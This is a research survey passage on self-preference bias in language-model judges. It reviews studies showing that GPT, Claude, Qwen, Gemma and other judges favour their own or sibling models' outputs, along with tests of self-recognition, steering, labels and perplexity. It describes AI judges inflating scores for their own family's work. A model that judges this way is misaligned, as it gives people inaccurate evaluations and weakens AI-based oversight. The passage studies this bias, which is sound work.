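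The calculation does not measure how much the two OpenAI models favor each other over outsiders. A ratio of 12 or 20 partly reflects mistakes that are hard to spot. It can also come from only a few errors, since GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code and must rarely have overlooked any model's failures. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how often the 12 judges had assessed it correctly, GPT-5's ratio for its own answers was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. They did not repeat this check for siblings.

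The medical ratios probably understate favoritism, because the five judges that set the standard included one from each family. Leaving the judge's own family out of that standard raised GPT-5's own-answer ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

Some older judges seem to have favored their siblings more than themselves. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts and score all the answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained people scored every answer on the same scales. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores justified, while Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did. Yet every GPT and Claude judge tended to overrate its siblings, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

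Part of this pattern could come from the human scores. If the human raters missed some of what made GPT and Claude answers good, every capable judge would score those answers above the human prediction. The method would count this as family bias for a GPT or Claude judge but not for a Llama or Mistral judge, because the underrated answers came from other families. The three raters' scores agreed only modestly after correcting for chance, so they probably did miss some of the answers' quality.

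Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly answer this objection by replacing the human scores with the average score from judges outside the family, which would also reflect any quality that the human raters missed. The family bias of GPT and Claude remained substantial, and it was still positive after they removed the two weakest models.

The own-model biases are small in absolute terms, at about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most scores were between 0.9 and 1, so a bias of this size is enough to change which of two leading models scores higher.

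Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for photograph captions in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. They had 12 models that accept images and text write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored every caption, with and without human captions for reference, which produced about 1.3 million scores. The researchers adjusted for the average and spread of the scores each judge gave, and then of the scores each generator received. The adjusted score shows how far a judge rates a generator's captions above or below the average judge's rating, in standard deviations.

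All 12 models had a positive adjusted preference for their own captions. When judging without reference captions, LLaVA-1.5 had an adjusted preference of 1.26 for its own captions, 1.40 for those of its successor LLaVA-NeXT, and 1.30 for those of the later LLaVA-OneVision. The older model favored its successors about as much as itself. Because the adjustment divides by the spread of scores for each generator, one extreme judge can distort the results. For example, LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL's captions very low scores, which roughly halved Qwen2.5-VL's measured preference for itself.

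### Families and tasks without a sibling preference

The same judge can favor its family on one task and disfavor it on another. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to comment on short stories and used larger models from the same three families to choose the better comments. They used three of the same judges as Awuni and colleagues, and the same measure of family bias. The table gives the lifts in percentage points.

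| Judge | Open-ended answers (Awuni and colleagues) | Comments on stories (Stahl and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +3.4 | +2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +7.6 | −2.8 |

The Qwen judge went from a clear preference for its family to a small bias against it. On the comments, the judges' average lift for their own families was only 1.2 points, and some pairings across families had larger lifts. For example, the Llama judge chose Qwen's comments 1.5 points more often than the other judges did, and the Qwen judge chose Llama's 2.4 points more often. Of the six ways to match the three judges with the three generators, matching each judge with its own family gives only the third-highest average lift. These results are therefore not evidence of a general family preference.

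One possible reason is that some of the comments came from models that Stahl and colleagues had retrained to be specific, address the biggest problem and suggest a fix. Retraining all three models toward the same goals may have made each less typical of its family. The instructions also told the judges what to look for, which left less room for their own preferences.

Llama judges show the weakest preference for siblings overall. They had the smallest lift in the main run by Awuni and colleagues and showed no family bias in the data of Spiliopoulou and colleagues. In the medical conversations, the Llama 4 judges overlooked siblings' failures less often than those of unrelated models, but on code they overlooked siblings' failures 1.2 times as often. Llama judges therefore favor siblings in some settings, and a test on a single task could miss this.

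A family preference can also run in only one direction. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's medical scores with the majority standard on a 100-point scale, adjusting for the judge's overall leniency. They observed that Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, especially the smallest, Gemma 3 4B. But some judges from other families overrated the 4B model about as much. The two larger Gemma judges overrated it by 3.1 and 4.4 points, while both Llama judges and two of the Qwen judges overrated it by 3.2 to 4.9 points.

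The 4B model is a clearer case of family preference. As a judge, it overrated its two larger siblings by 8.5 and 5.8 points, while no judge from another family overrated either of them by more than 0.7. The two larger models did not overrate the 4B model, each other, or themselves.

GPT-5 differed again on the same conversations. It scored itself about 4.6 points too high and its sibling 1.5 points too low, so its scores favored only its own model. The ratios for overlooked failures, however, showed GPT-5 favoring its sibling. The two measures can disagree because the ratios count only the criteria that an answer failed, while the scores count all criteria, some of which matter more than others.

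### What siblings have in common

Models in a family resemble each other partly because developers sometimes reuse training data or parts of older models when they build new ones. If this reuse causes the preference, judges should favor any model that shares enough of their training, whichever company released it.

The caption study provides suggestive but weak evidence that judges favor sibling models. Four of its 12 models use a Qwen language model to produce text, although not all of them come from Qwen's developer, Alibaba. Koyama and colleagues found that nine of the 12 cells in which one of these models judged another were positive. If each cell were equally likely to be positive or negative, nine or more positives would occur about 7% of the time. This group had the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four models. The evidence is weak because the 12 cells are not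 independent and the count ignores how large the preferences were.

The LLaVA models descend more directly from one another. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training examples and the component that passes image information to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision was built partly on material from LLaVA-NeXT, including image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. LLaVA-1.5's preference for both successors fits this history, but the study did not vary what the models inherited, so it cannot show which shared part matters.

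Training data can also link models from different families. Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by an existing model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges related to the model that wrote the training text, either because the two are the same model, because one inherits from the other, or because both belong to the same family. Judges favored the students of related models across several models and benchmarks.

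For example, suppose a developer trains a small model on answers written by GPT-4 and then asks GPT-4 to grade it. GPT-4 did not write the small model's answers, and the small model may come from another company. GPT-4 may still give it an inflated score because the small model learned to answer like GPT-4. An earlier version of the paper, *Preference Leakage* (2025), reports that the bias was stronger for smaller student models and for some types of question, and describes it as especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

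These results link the preference to training data more closely than comparisons of released models can, because sibling models share many things besides data. But they don't show whether the student learns a style the judge likes or the judge's standards for a good answer, such as which details to include. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* similarly lists shared writing styles, reasoning patterns and standards as possible causes of family preference, without choosing between them.

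Among the caption models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favored each other's captions, even though they come from different developers. Koyama and colleagues suggest that similar training goals or a circular flow of data between models could explain this, but they cannot check because the companies do not disclose their training data.

Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because they train on each other's text or on similar data, and that there is no settled way to measure this. The studies of family preference still use models from other companies as their unrelated baseline. If some of those models were trained on text from the judge's family, the judge will favor them too, which raises the baseline and makes the measured family preference too low.

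## Can models recognize their own writing, and does that cause the preference?

A judge can give higher ratings to text by models in its own family, or by models that learned from it, simply because it favors the features these texts share. Under the recognition theory, by contrast, a judge rates its own text higher because it detects that it wrote the text. Supporting this theory takes evidence that judges can identify their own text, and separate evidence that doing so changes their verdicts.

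### The experiment behind the theory

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that come with human-written summaries, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize them. In the main test, a model saw an article with its own summary and another writer's, and had to say which one it had written. In a separate prompt, it had to say which one was better. The researchers asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary. This gave each model a recognition score and a preference score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means guessing for recognition and indifference for preference.

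Before any training, GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could all tell their summaries most easily from human ones. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 had difficulty telling its own from GPT-4's. When the models saw one summary at a time and had to answer yes or no, only GPT-4 did clearly better than chance, although it rarely said that any summary was its own, even when it was. When the order of the summaries was swapped, Llama 2 reversed its preference on 89% of pairs, as would a model that chose the summary in the same position 94% of the time.

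The researchers had no human ratings of which summaries were better, so their evidence of favoritism is indirect. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1, so both must have preferred their own summary on some articles. But a difference in judging skill could also produce a sum above 1. Suppose GPT-4's summary is always better, and GPT-4 correctly identifies it as better 80% of the time, but GPT-3.5 does so only 60% of the time. GPT-4 then picks its own summary 80% of the time and GPT-3.5 picks its own 40% of the time, so the scores add up to 1.2 although neither model favors itself.

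The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to change how well they recognized their own summaries. Each example showed an article and two numbered summaries, and the correct answer was the number of the model's own summary. After training on 500 articles, both models identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Their preference for those summaries rose roughly linearly with recognition. Training on one news collection also raised both recognition and preference on the other.

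Better writing did not justify the fine-tuned models' growing preference for their own text, since judges chose their summaries over the original models' only 46% of the time. To check whether any training would have had the same effect, the researchers also trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to always answer "1", and to answer at random. These models showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the others.

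Panickssery and colleagues read this as support for their theory, because recognition predicts preference however training shifts recognition. But the same linear relationship would appear if the model answered both questions by favoring the same feature of the text. Suppose GPT-3.5 writes long summaries, and training on length makes it choose the longer summary whichever question it is asked, regardless of who wrote it. Its recognition and preference scores would both rise.

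The recognition training has a similar weakness. It teaches a model to answer "1" or "2" based on features of its own style, and the preference question then shows the same kind of pair and asks for the same kind of answer, so the model may just be repeating what it learned in training. The researchers wrote that the correlation does not prove causation, and suggested rewording the texts to hide the author and checking whether the preference falls.

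### Recognition, or a guess at quality?

Three months later, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) reported no consistent recognition in ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3. The researchers based their test on security questions, such as a bank's question about a customer's first pet. Each model wrote questions whose answers should let it recognize itself. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that revealed a model's name. Finally, each model had to pick out its own answer from two, three or five.

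Some models scored above chance and others well below it, and stronger models tended to score higher. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked which answer was better instead of which was the model's own. They concluded that the models pick the answer they rate as best, whoever wrote it. This makes a strong model appear to recognize its own answers and a weak one appear to mistake another model's answers for its own. On a few questions, a model did identify its own answer more than 90% of the time, mostly because of a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting.

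*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then read all ten models' texts and said whether it had written each one. On average the models scored 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Both scores are below the 90% a model would get by always answering "no", since it had written only one text in ten.

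A model can score below 90% and still have some ability to recognize its own writing. For example, a model that claims 60% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's can partly tell them apart, but its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 78%. Most models did not show this pattern. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text, and GLM claimed nearly half of all texts.

In a second task, the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the 10% expected by chance. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so its correct answers about its own texts are not evidence that it recognized them. Telling the models in advance that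 one of the ten had written each text barely changed the results.

In their written reasoning, the models often linked good writing with GPT and Claude, which they took to be the top models, and this suggests where their guesses came from. A model can also fail this test because it does not know its own name or is cautious about claiming authorship. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" because it believed that model had not come out yet. In another, it was unsure and leaned toward "no" because it thought claiming authorship would be unwise.

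St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues investigated why the earlier results conflicted in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026). They tested up to 21 models from seven providers on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, and varied how they presented the texts. Recognition scores were higher and more spread out when a model compared two texts than when it judged one. This explains part of the disagreement, because Panickssery and colleagues relied mainly on pairs and Bai and colleagues on single texts.

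Text quality also explains part of the models' recognition accuracy. When models chose between two texts, their accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each 100 points by which they outscored the other writer on Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes. They almost always identified their own text against much weaker writers and fell below chance against stronger ones. Models that claimed their own text more often also preferred it more often. Depending on the kind of text, one rate explained 61% to 89% of the variation in the other across models.

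Some apparent recognition remained after this. For a rival of equal rating, the fitted accuracy was above one half for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly so for 17. St. Amand and colleagues take this as recognition that quality doesn't explain. It could also be own-model preference, since a judge that claims whichever text it likes better as its own, and slightly prefers its own text, would score above one half without recognizing anything. The correlation between recognition and preference is therefore weak evidence about which causes which.

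For most models up to 2025, these results rule out the strict version of the theory, in which a judge recognizes that it wrote a text and then rewards it. A judge that cannot recognize its own text can still favor it, because it may prefer features that its own text tends to have. Recognition has become a more plausible cause with the newest models. Desai and colleagues found that some of them can usually name the developer when a text comes from a leading company's model.

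### Signs of authorship inside the model

A model may detect its own text without being able to report it, so several groups have examined models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads. A particular pattern in these numbers, called a direction, can correspond to an idea. In steering, researchers add or remove a direction while the model runs and see how its answers change.

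In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct could tell its own text from human text on all four of their text collections. But its text was usually longer than the human text and often longer than other models', and it used length as a clue. Once the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own text from human text but could barely tell it from other chat models' text. The base version of Llama 3, which lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, performed at or near chance.

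The researchers then compared the model's activations on model and human texts, using 290 pairs that it had judged correctly, and took the average difference as a "self" direction. Adding this direction in the middle layers made the model claim to have written a text nearly 100% of the time, and subtracting it made the model deny having written a text nearly 100% of the time. Removing the direction cut the share of texts that the model claimed from about half to under 30%. Applying it only to the words of one text in a pair also shifted the model's answer about which text it had written.

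So the direction controls claims of authorship. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. This pattern fits text that sounds like a chat assistant more closely than text written by Llama 3 in particular.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports similar evidence from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which was asked whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries, about the same for those by its base version, and close to zero for human ones. In its normal role, it gave 0.89 for summaries it had written when told to write as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. The model recognized the voice of its usual assistant role and rejected its own text in a different voice. A judge that rewards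 this voice might also reward it in other companies' assistants, which would be a general preference for model text.

The strongest sign that models respond differently to their own text than to other models' text comes from a comparison across model families. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models from different families answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. They measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word. Each model was least uncertain on its own answers. This would happen once in 3,125 times if each model were equally likely to have its lowest entropy on any of the five models' answers. The effect was absent in the smallest models, grew with size, and did not appear in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B.

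G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, because the model responds differently to its own text without being asked who wrote it. So far, we can learn little from this about judging, because they did not ask the models to choose between the answers. The rival explanation, that models like predictable text, also assumes that a model is less uncertain about its own text. The matrix has only one model per family, so it cannot show whether other models from the same family would have had the same effect.

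They also found that models can report when someone else has written the opening of their answer, but through a different internal process. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models do this by checking the text against their own earlier intentions. A judge that reads an answer in a new conversation has no earlier intentions to check the text against, so this ability would not help it.

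In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) directly steered a model's preference for its own text. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three judges from other model families decided which summary was better. The researchers then built steering directions that pushed Llama away from unjustified choices of its own summary. Three of the four directions reversed 97% of these choices. They also reversed 47% to 93% of the choices in which Llama had rightly picked its own summary, and 20% to 50% of those in which it had rightly picked GPT-3.5's.

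A direction that steers a judge away from its own summaries, whether or not they are better, does not improve its judgment of quality. The direction could act on authorship or on style. Barzdukas and colleagues did not measure whether the judge recognizes its own writing, and Ackerman and Panickssery did not measure preference. Removing the authorship direction and then measuring the same judge's preferences would test whether the two results are connected.

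### Changing what the judge can recognize

The most direct evidence that recognition and preference are correlated comes from a study that disguised the text. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. Each model then compared its own answers with the others'. The researchers focused on pairs in which the judge was wrong and the other model was right, so any vote for itself was a mistake. In these pairs, the judge's recognition of its answer and its preference for that answer correlated at r = 0.63.

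The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges became worse at recognizing their own answers and voted for their own wrong answers less often. Since worse wording might explain the drop in votes, the researchers also showed the altered answers to judges that had not written them. Those judges changed their votes much less, and human raters found the original and altered versions equally good. The effect therefore depends on whether the judge wrote the answer.

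In the next test, the researchers had the judge rewrite its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Recognition and preference both rose, although the theory predicted that recognition would fall to chance and the preference would disappear. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when style gives no clue, a judge claims and favors the answer it agrees with. In that case, recognition does not cause the preference, because agreement causes both.

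Another test compared the effects of style and agreement by giving the rival's correct option an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option an explanation written by the rival. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option when it was explained in their own words, while the two weaker models became more likely to choose their own wrong option. For stronger judges, then, familiar wording can outweigh agreement, although the test doesn't show that they recognized the wording as theirs. Predictability could also explain the result of the first test, because swapping two words makes a text slightly less predictable to the model that wrote it.

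St. Amand and colleagues tried to separate authorship from style by training models to claim text they hadn't written. They first repeated the approach of Panickssery and colleagues with three small models, then had the models rank answers to 805 everyday requests. After training on pairs of chat answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

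They then trained GPT-OSS 20B to say that it had written Qwen's text, and it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places, more than it had moved its own after the ordinary training. Qwen, trained to claim the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, moved the larger model's answers up by 0.33 places. The preference followed whichever text the model had learned to claim, so the ordinary training does more than make a model better at noticing differences in style.

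Training GPT-OSS to answer "mine" whenever it sees Qwen's text may still teach it to like Qwen's style, because the training also rewards it for choosing texts with Qwen's features. A control could train it to pick the same texts in answer to a question that does not mention its own authorship, such as "Which text is by writer A?". If its preference for Qwen's answers then rose just as much, the idea of "self" would have contributed nothing to the increase.

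### Names without texts

Changing only the stated author of a text is a cleaner way to test whether a judge favors text it identifies as its own, because neither quality nor style can explain a change in the verdict. Panickssery and colleagues did this by swapping the labels on pairs of summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labeled as their own, even though another writer had produced it. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other news dataset or for Llama 2.

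Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested preferences for model names rather than for text. They gave a model a list of positive and negative words and had it write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each. The table shows how often GPT-4o favored GPT, by writing "GPT" after a positive word or the rival's name after a negative one.

| Setting | GPT against Claude | GPT against Gemini |
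|---|---|---|
| Public website | 90% | 98% |
| Developer interface, no name given | 51% | 53% |
| Developer interface, told it is ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| Developer interface, told it is the rival | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The public website probably gives GPT-4o a hidden instruction that begins by telling it that it is ChatGPT. The developer interface does not, and there GPT-4o's preference for itself vanished. When it was told that it was the rival model, its preference switched almost completely to the rival. The results were similar for most other models, though Gemini stayed close to neutral between itself and GPT when it was told that it was GPT. Merely mentioning a name did not have this effect, since "You are not ChatGPT" often increased the preference for the rival instead. An instruction to be neutral did not remove the bias either, which Lehr and colleagues take as evidence against mere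 role-play.

GPT-4o had the same training and wrote in the same way in all the API runs. Its preference reversed when one line of instructions changed, so the preference cannot come from familiarity with its own prose. The model favors whatever name it has for itself, and this doesn't show how it would rank two unsigned product descriptions.

Real model names also carry reputations that can affect scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favor itself and Gemini to rate itself lower, but both patterns could arise if the models shared an opinion of the two names. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model".

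They also removed prose from the comparison by having ten current models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. A simple program identified the model behind 51% of the sets, against 10% by chance, so the models had recognizable habits. Every model then scored all 300 unlabeled sets from 1 to 7.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score. The gap shrank to 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) once the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly every set the same scores. Agreement about content, which may have caused the favoritism in the medical study, therefore did not raise the scores judges gave their own sets, at least for story ideas.

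Labels had a much larger effect. For each judge, the researchers matched sets of its own with other models' sets that it had scored about equally, then showed it every set labeled as "your own selection" and as "another language model". Sets scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own, regardless of which model had made them. The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. All ten judges gave higher scores under their own label. Compared with their unlabeled scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro raised sets labeled as their own, GPT-5.5 lowered sets labeled as another model's, and six judges did both.

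The effect was smaller on full research proposals, where the same labels changed the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10. A "self" label raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility.

Judges in these experiments often rate a text higher when told that they wrote it, which supports the second half of the recognition theory. The experiments don't test the first half, that judges can recognize their own writing, because they tell the judge who the author is. In the cross-family matrices, judges usually see no labels, so the author's name can affect the verdict only if the judge identifies the author unprompted. If that were the main cause of the preference for their own text, revealing the names should strengthen the preference in judges that had failed to identify the authors. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the names slightly weakened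 it.

Labels matter more when a system marks a text as the judge's own, as when a model reviews its own draft in the same conversation. But Guey and Bougault found no sign that models favored their own text when reviewing corrections to their drafts.

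## Do judges simply prefer text they find predictable?

A judge could favor text it finds predictable without recognizing its own writing, so this rival explanation could also apply to the many models that fail recognition tests.

### How one quantity could produce every preference

Researchers usually calculate perplexity from logarithms. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, write it in this form:

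perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token, given everything before it))

N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a judge reads a four-token text and gives its tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.125, 0.5 and 0.125. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −2.08, −0.69 and −2.08, which average −1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or about 4. On average, the judge was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Replacing the third token with a synonym that has a probability of 0.031 raises the perplexity to 8 if the other probabilities stay the same. In a text of 100 tokens, the same swap would raise it by only about 3%.

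A text's predictability should be measured with the question or prompt included as context. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) at first measured the predictability of short stories without the writing prompt. A one-word story, "Silence", had an average surprise of 6.2 nats (natural-log units) per token, or a perplexity of about 490, because the model had no information about what the text would be about. They fixed this by putting the prompt before every story.

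When perplexity is computed with the question included, it reflects content as well as style. A judge that would answer "Paris" will assign "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon", however the sentence is phrased. A preference for predictable text could therefore look like a preference for answers that match the judge's own.

A single preference for predictable text can look like separate preferences for a judge's own text, its family's text and language models' text in general. Suppose a judge's log-odds of choosing a text rise by 0.5 for every nat per token by which that text is less surprising than its rival. Suppose also that the judge's average surprise, in nats per token, is 0.6 for its own text, 0.7 for a sibling's, 1.4 for another family's and 2.0 for a human's. These numbers are invented, although 0.7 and 1.4 are close to what Awuni and colleagues measured within and between families.

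| Text competing with a human's | Advantage in nats | Log-odds | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 1.4 | 0.70 | 67% |
| A sibling's | 1.3 | 0.65 | 66% |
| Another family's | 0.6 | 0.30 | 57% |

In a cross-family matrix, a preference for predictable text would by itself produce a general preference for model text, a clear preference for text from the judge's own family, and a very small advantage for the judge's own text over its sibling's.

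Wataoka and colleagues found that each of the six models they could check gave its own answers a lower average perplexity than other models' answers, meaning its own answers were more predictable to it. Huang and colleagues compared human passages with model-written versions meant to keep the same meaning. Llama 3 8B gave the model-written versions lower perplexity, and Qwen3 8B did so in all 12 collections of passages.

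Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much of this predictability different families share. They followed two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. Each starts as a base model that only predicts text, then imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference. At every stage, the models wrote stories for the same ten prompts. Stories by Zephyr's base model were fairly unpredictable to the OLMo-2 base model, with a perplexity of about 8.2. Perplexity fell to about 4.9 for stories Zephyr wrote after imitating example answers. When Zephyr's base model read OLMo-2's stories, the drop was smaller, from about 6.8 to 5.7. Training a model as an assistant made its writing more predictable even to a model from an unrelated family.

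To isolate the family-specific part of the change, the researchers measured how much more familiar a story was to a family's trained model than to its base model, then subtracted the same figure for the other family. This part made up about 68% of the change from the least to the most familiar stage for OLMo-2, and 46% for Zephyr. The totals are somewhat too large because models at both ends of the scale were partly scoring their own stories. Still, shared predictability could produce a general preference for model text, and the family-specific part could add a preference for text from the same family.

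### At equal perplexity, does authorship still matter?

Wataoka and colleagues tested the explanation on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. In each, a person had compared answers to the same request by two models. Eight of those models then judged the same pairs in both orders. To measure self-preference, the researchers compared how often a judge agreed with people in two situations:

bias = agreement when people preferred the judge's answer − agreement when people preferred the other answer

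GPT-4 agreed with people on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs in which they preferred its answer, or 94.5%. It agreed on only 118 of the 278 pairs in which they preferred the other answer, or 42.5%. Its bias was therefore 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520, the highest of the eight.

That figure is weaker evidence of favoritism than it looks, because GPT-4's answers usually were better and people sometimes vote for the worse answer. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs and that people get 10% of their votes wrong. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4's answers but only 32% of the votes for other models' answers, since most of those votes would be mistakes. Its bias would be 0.67 even though it had no self-preference. The same arithmetic gives a negative bias to a model whose answers are usually worse, which may be why three of the eight judges scored slightly below zero.

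The perplexity test does not depend on this measure. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much more predictable one answer was to the judge than the other, and grouped the pairs by the size of the difference. Most of the six judges they could test chose the more predictable answer more often as the difference grew. Four of them (both sizes of Vicuna, Koala and an OpenAssistant model) showed this tendency more strongly than people did.

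The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, the same four judges treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same. This is expected if perplexity explains the preference, but not if strict self-recognition does. The researchers compared the two groups in plots and did not estimate how large any remaining own-model preference might be, so they could have missed a small one.

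Wataoka and colleagues left GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 out of the test because they could not obtain the probabilities these models assign to a given text. The explanation therefore has no direct support for the judge with the largest measured bias. To fill the gap, the researchers added several Llama models, all of which responded more strongly to perplexity than people did. But the conversations contained no answers by those Llama models, so the researchers could not use them to test whether a judge treats its own text differently.

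GPT-4's disputed choices suggest a related cause. Asked to list blue items, GPT-4 began by saying it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that a model like GPT-4 may reward answers that follow the policies it learned in training. Such a model would probably also find its own kind of disclaimer predictable, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart without the missing probabilities.

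Length could also have affected the results. The researchers don't describe controlling for it, and longer answers may have lower perplexity per token because a text becomes easier to predict as it goes on. A judge that prefers long answers could then appear to prefer predictable ones.

### How much of the family preference does it account for?

Awuni and colleagues tested whether predictability could explain the preference for siblings, controlling for length and strength. For each comparison, they recorded how much more probable per token the judge found one answer than the other, and added this difference to a statistical model of the judges' choices.

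Without a control for predictability, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.299, or about 7 percentage points from an even contest. With the control, the increase fell by 61% to 0.116, or about 3 percentage points, but was still statistically significant (p = 0.006). Each additional standard deviation of predictability was associated with a 0.144 increase in the log-odds of winning (p = 0.000007).

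Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that predictability causes 61% of the family preference, partly because something else may cause both. If two Qwen models learned from the same data, one might find the other's answers predictable and also have similar standards for a good answer. Those shared standards could cause the preference even if predictability had no effect. A judge may also find an answer predictable partly because it is good, in which case controlling for predictability also removes some of the effect of real quality.

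Another reason is that in models that work with log-odds, adding a variable can change the other coefficients even when it is unrelated to the other variables. Suppose a judge's log-odds of choosing its own family's text are −2 for half of the pairs and +2 for the other half, so the family's average share is 50%. If the judge then gives its family a bonus of 1.0 in log-odds, the average share rises to 61%, which corresponds to a log-odds of only 0.45. An analysis that ignores the two kinds of pair would give a bonus of 0.45, and one that includes them would give 1.0, although both kinds are equally common with and without the bonus. The distortion is much smaller for effects the size of Awuni's, and the coefficient rises in this example, whereas they found a drop. Still, the change in a coefficient doesn't measure what share of the effect the added variable explains.

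The true share could also be higher than 61%, because the predictability measure covers only the first 400 characters of each answer. If those characters don't represent the rest of the answer well, predictability could also explain some of the remaining 0.116.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar leftover in a different bias, the preference of many judges for answers in English. They showed judges a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, often in different languages, and told them to ignore the language. To keep phrasing from distorting the perplexity, they had GPT-4.1 put each answer into the judge's own style and then counted only the tokens that carried the answer:

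perplexity of the answer = exp(−(1/M) × Σ ln p(answer token, given everything before it))

where M is the number of those tokens. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for many languages, still chose an English answer more often when its rival was in Chinese than when both were in English.

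Adding the language to the analysis improved its predictions most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. Zhou and colleagues caution that their perplexity figures are noisy, which would make the language look more important than it is. Noisy perplexity figures could also exaggerate any family preference that remains after an analysis accounts for perplexity.

### What happens when both texts have the same style?

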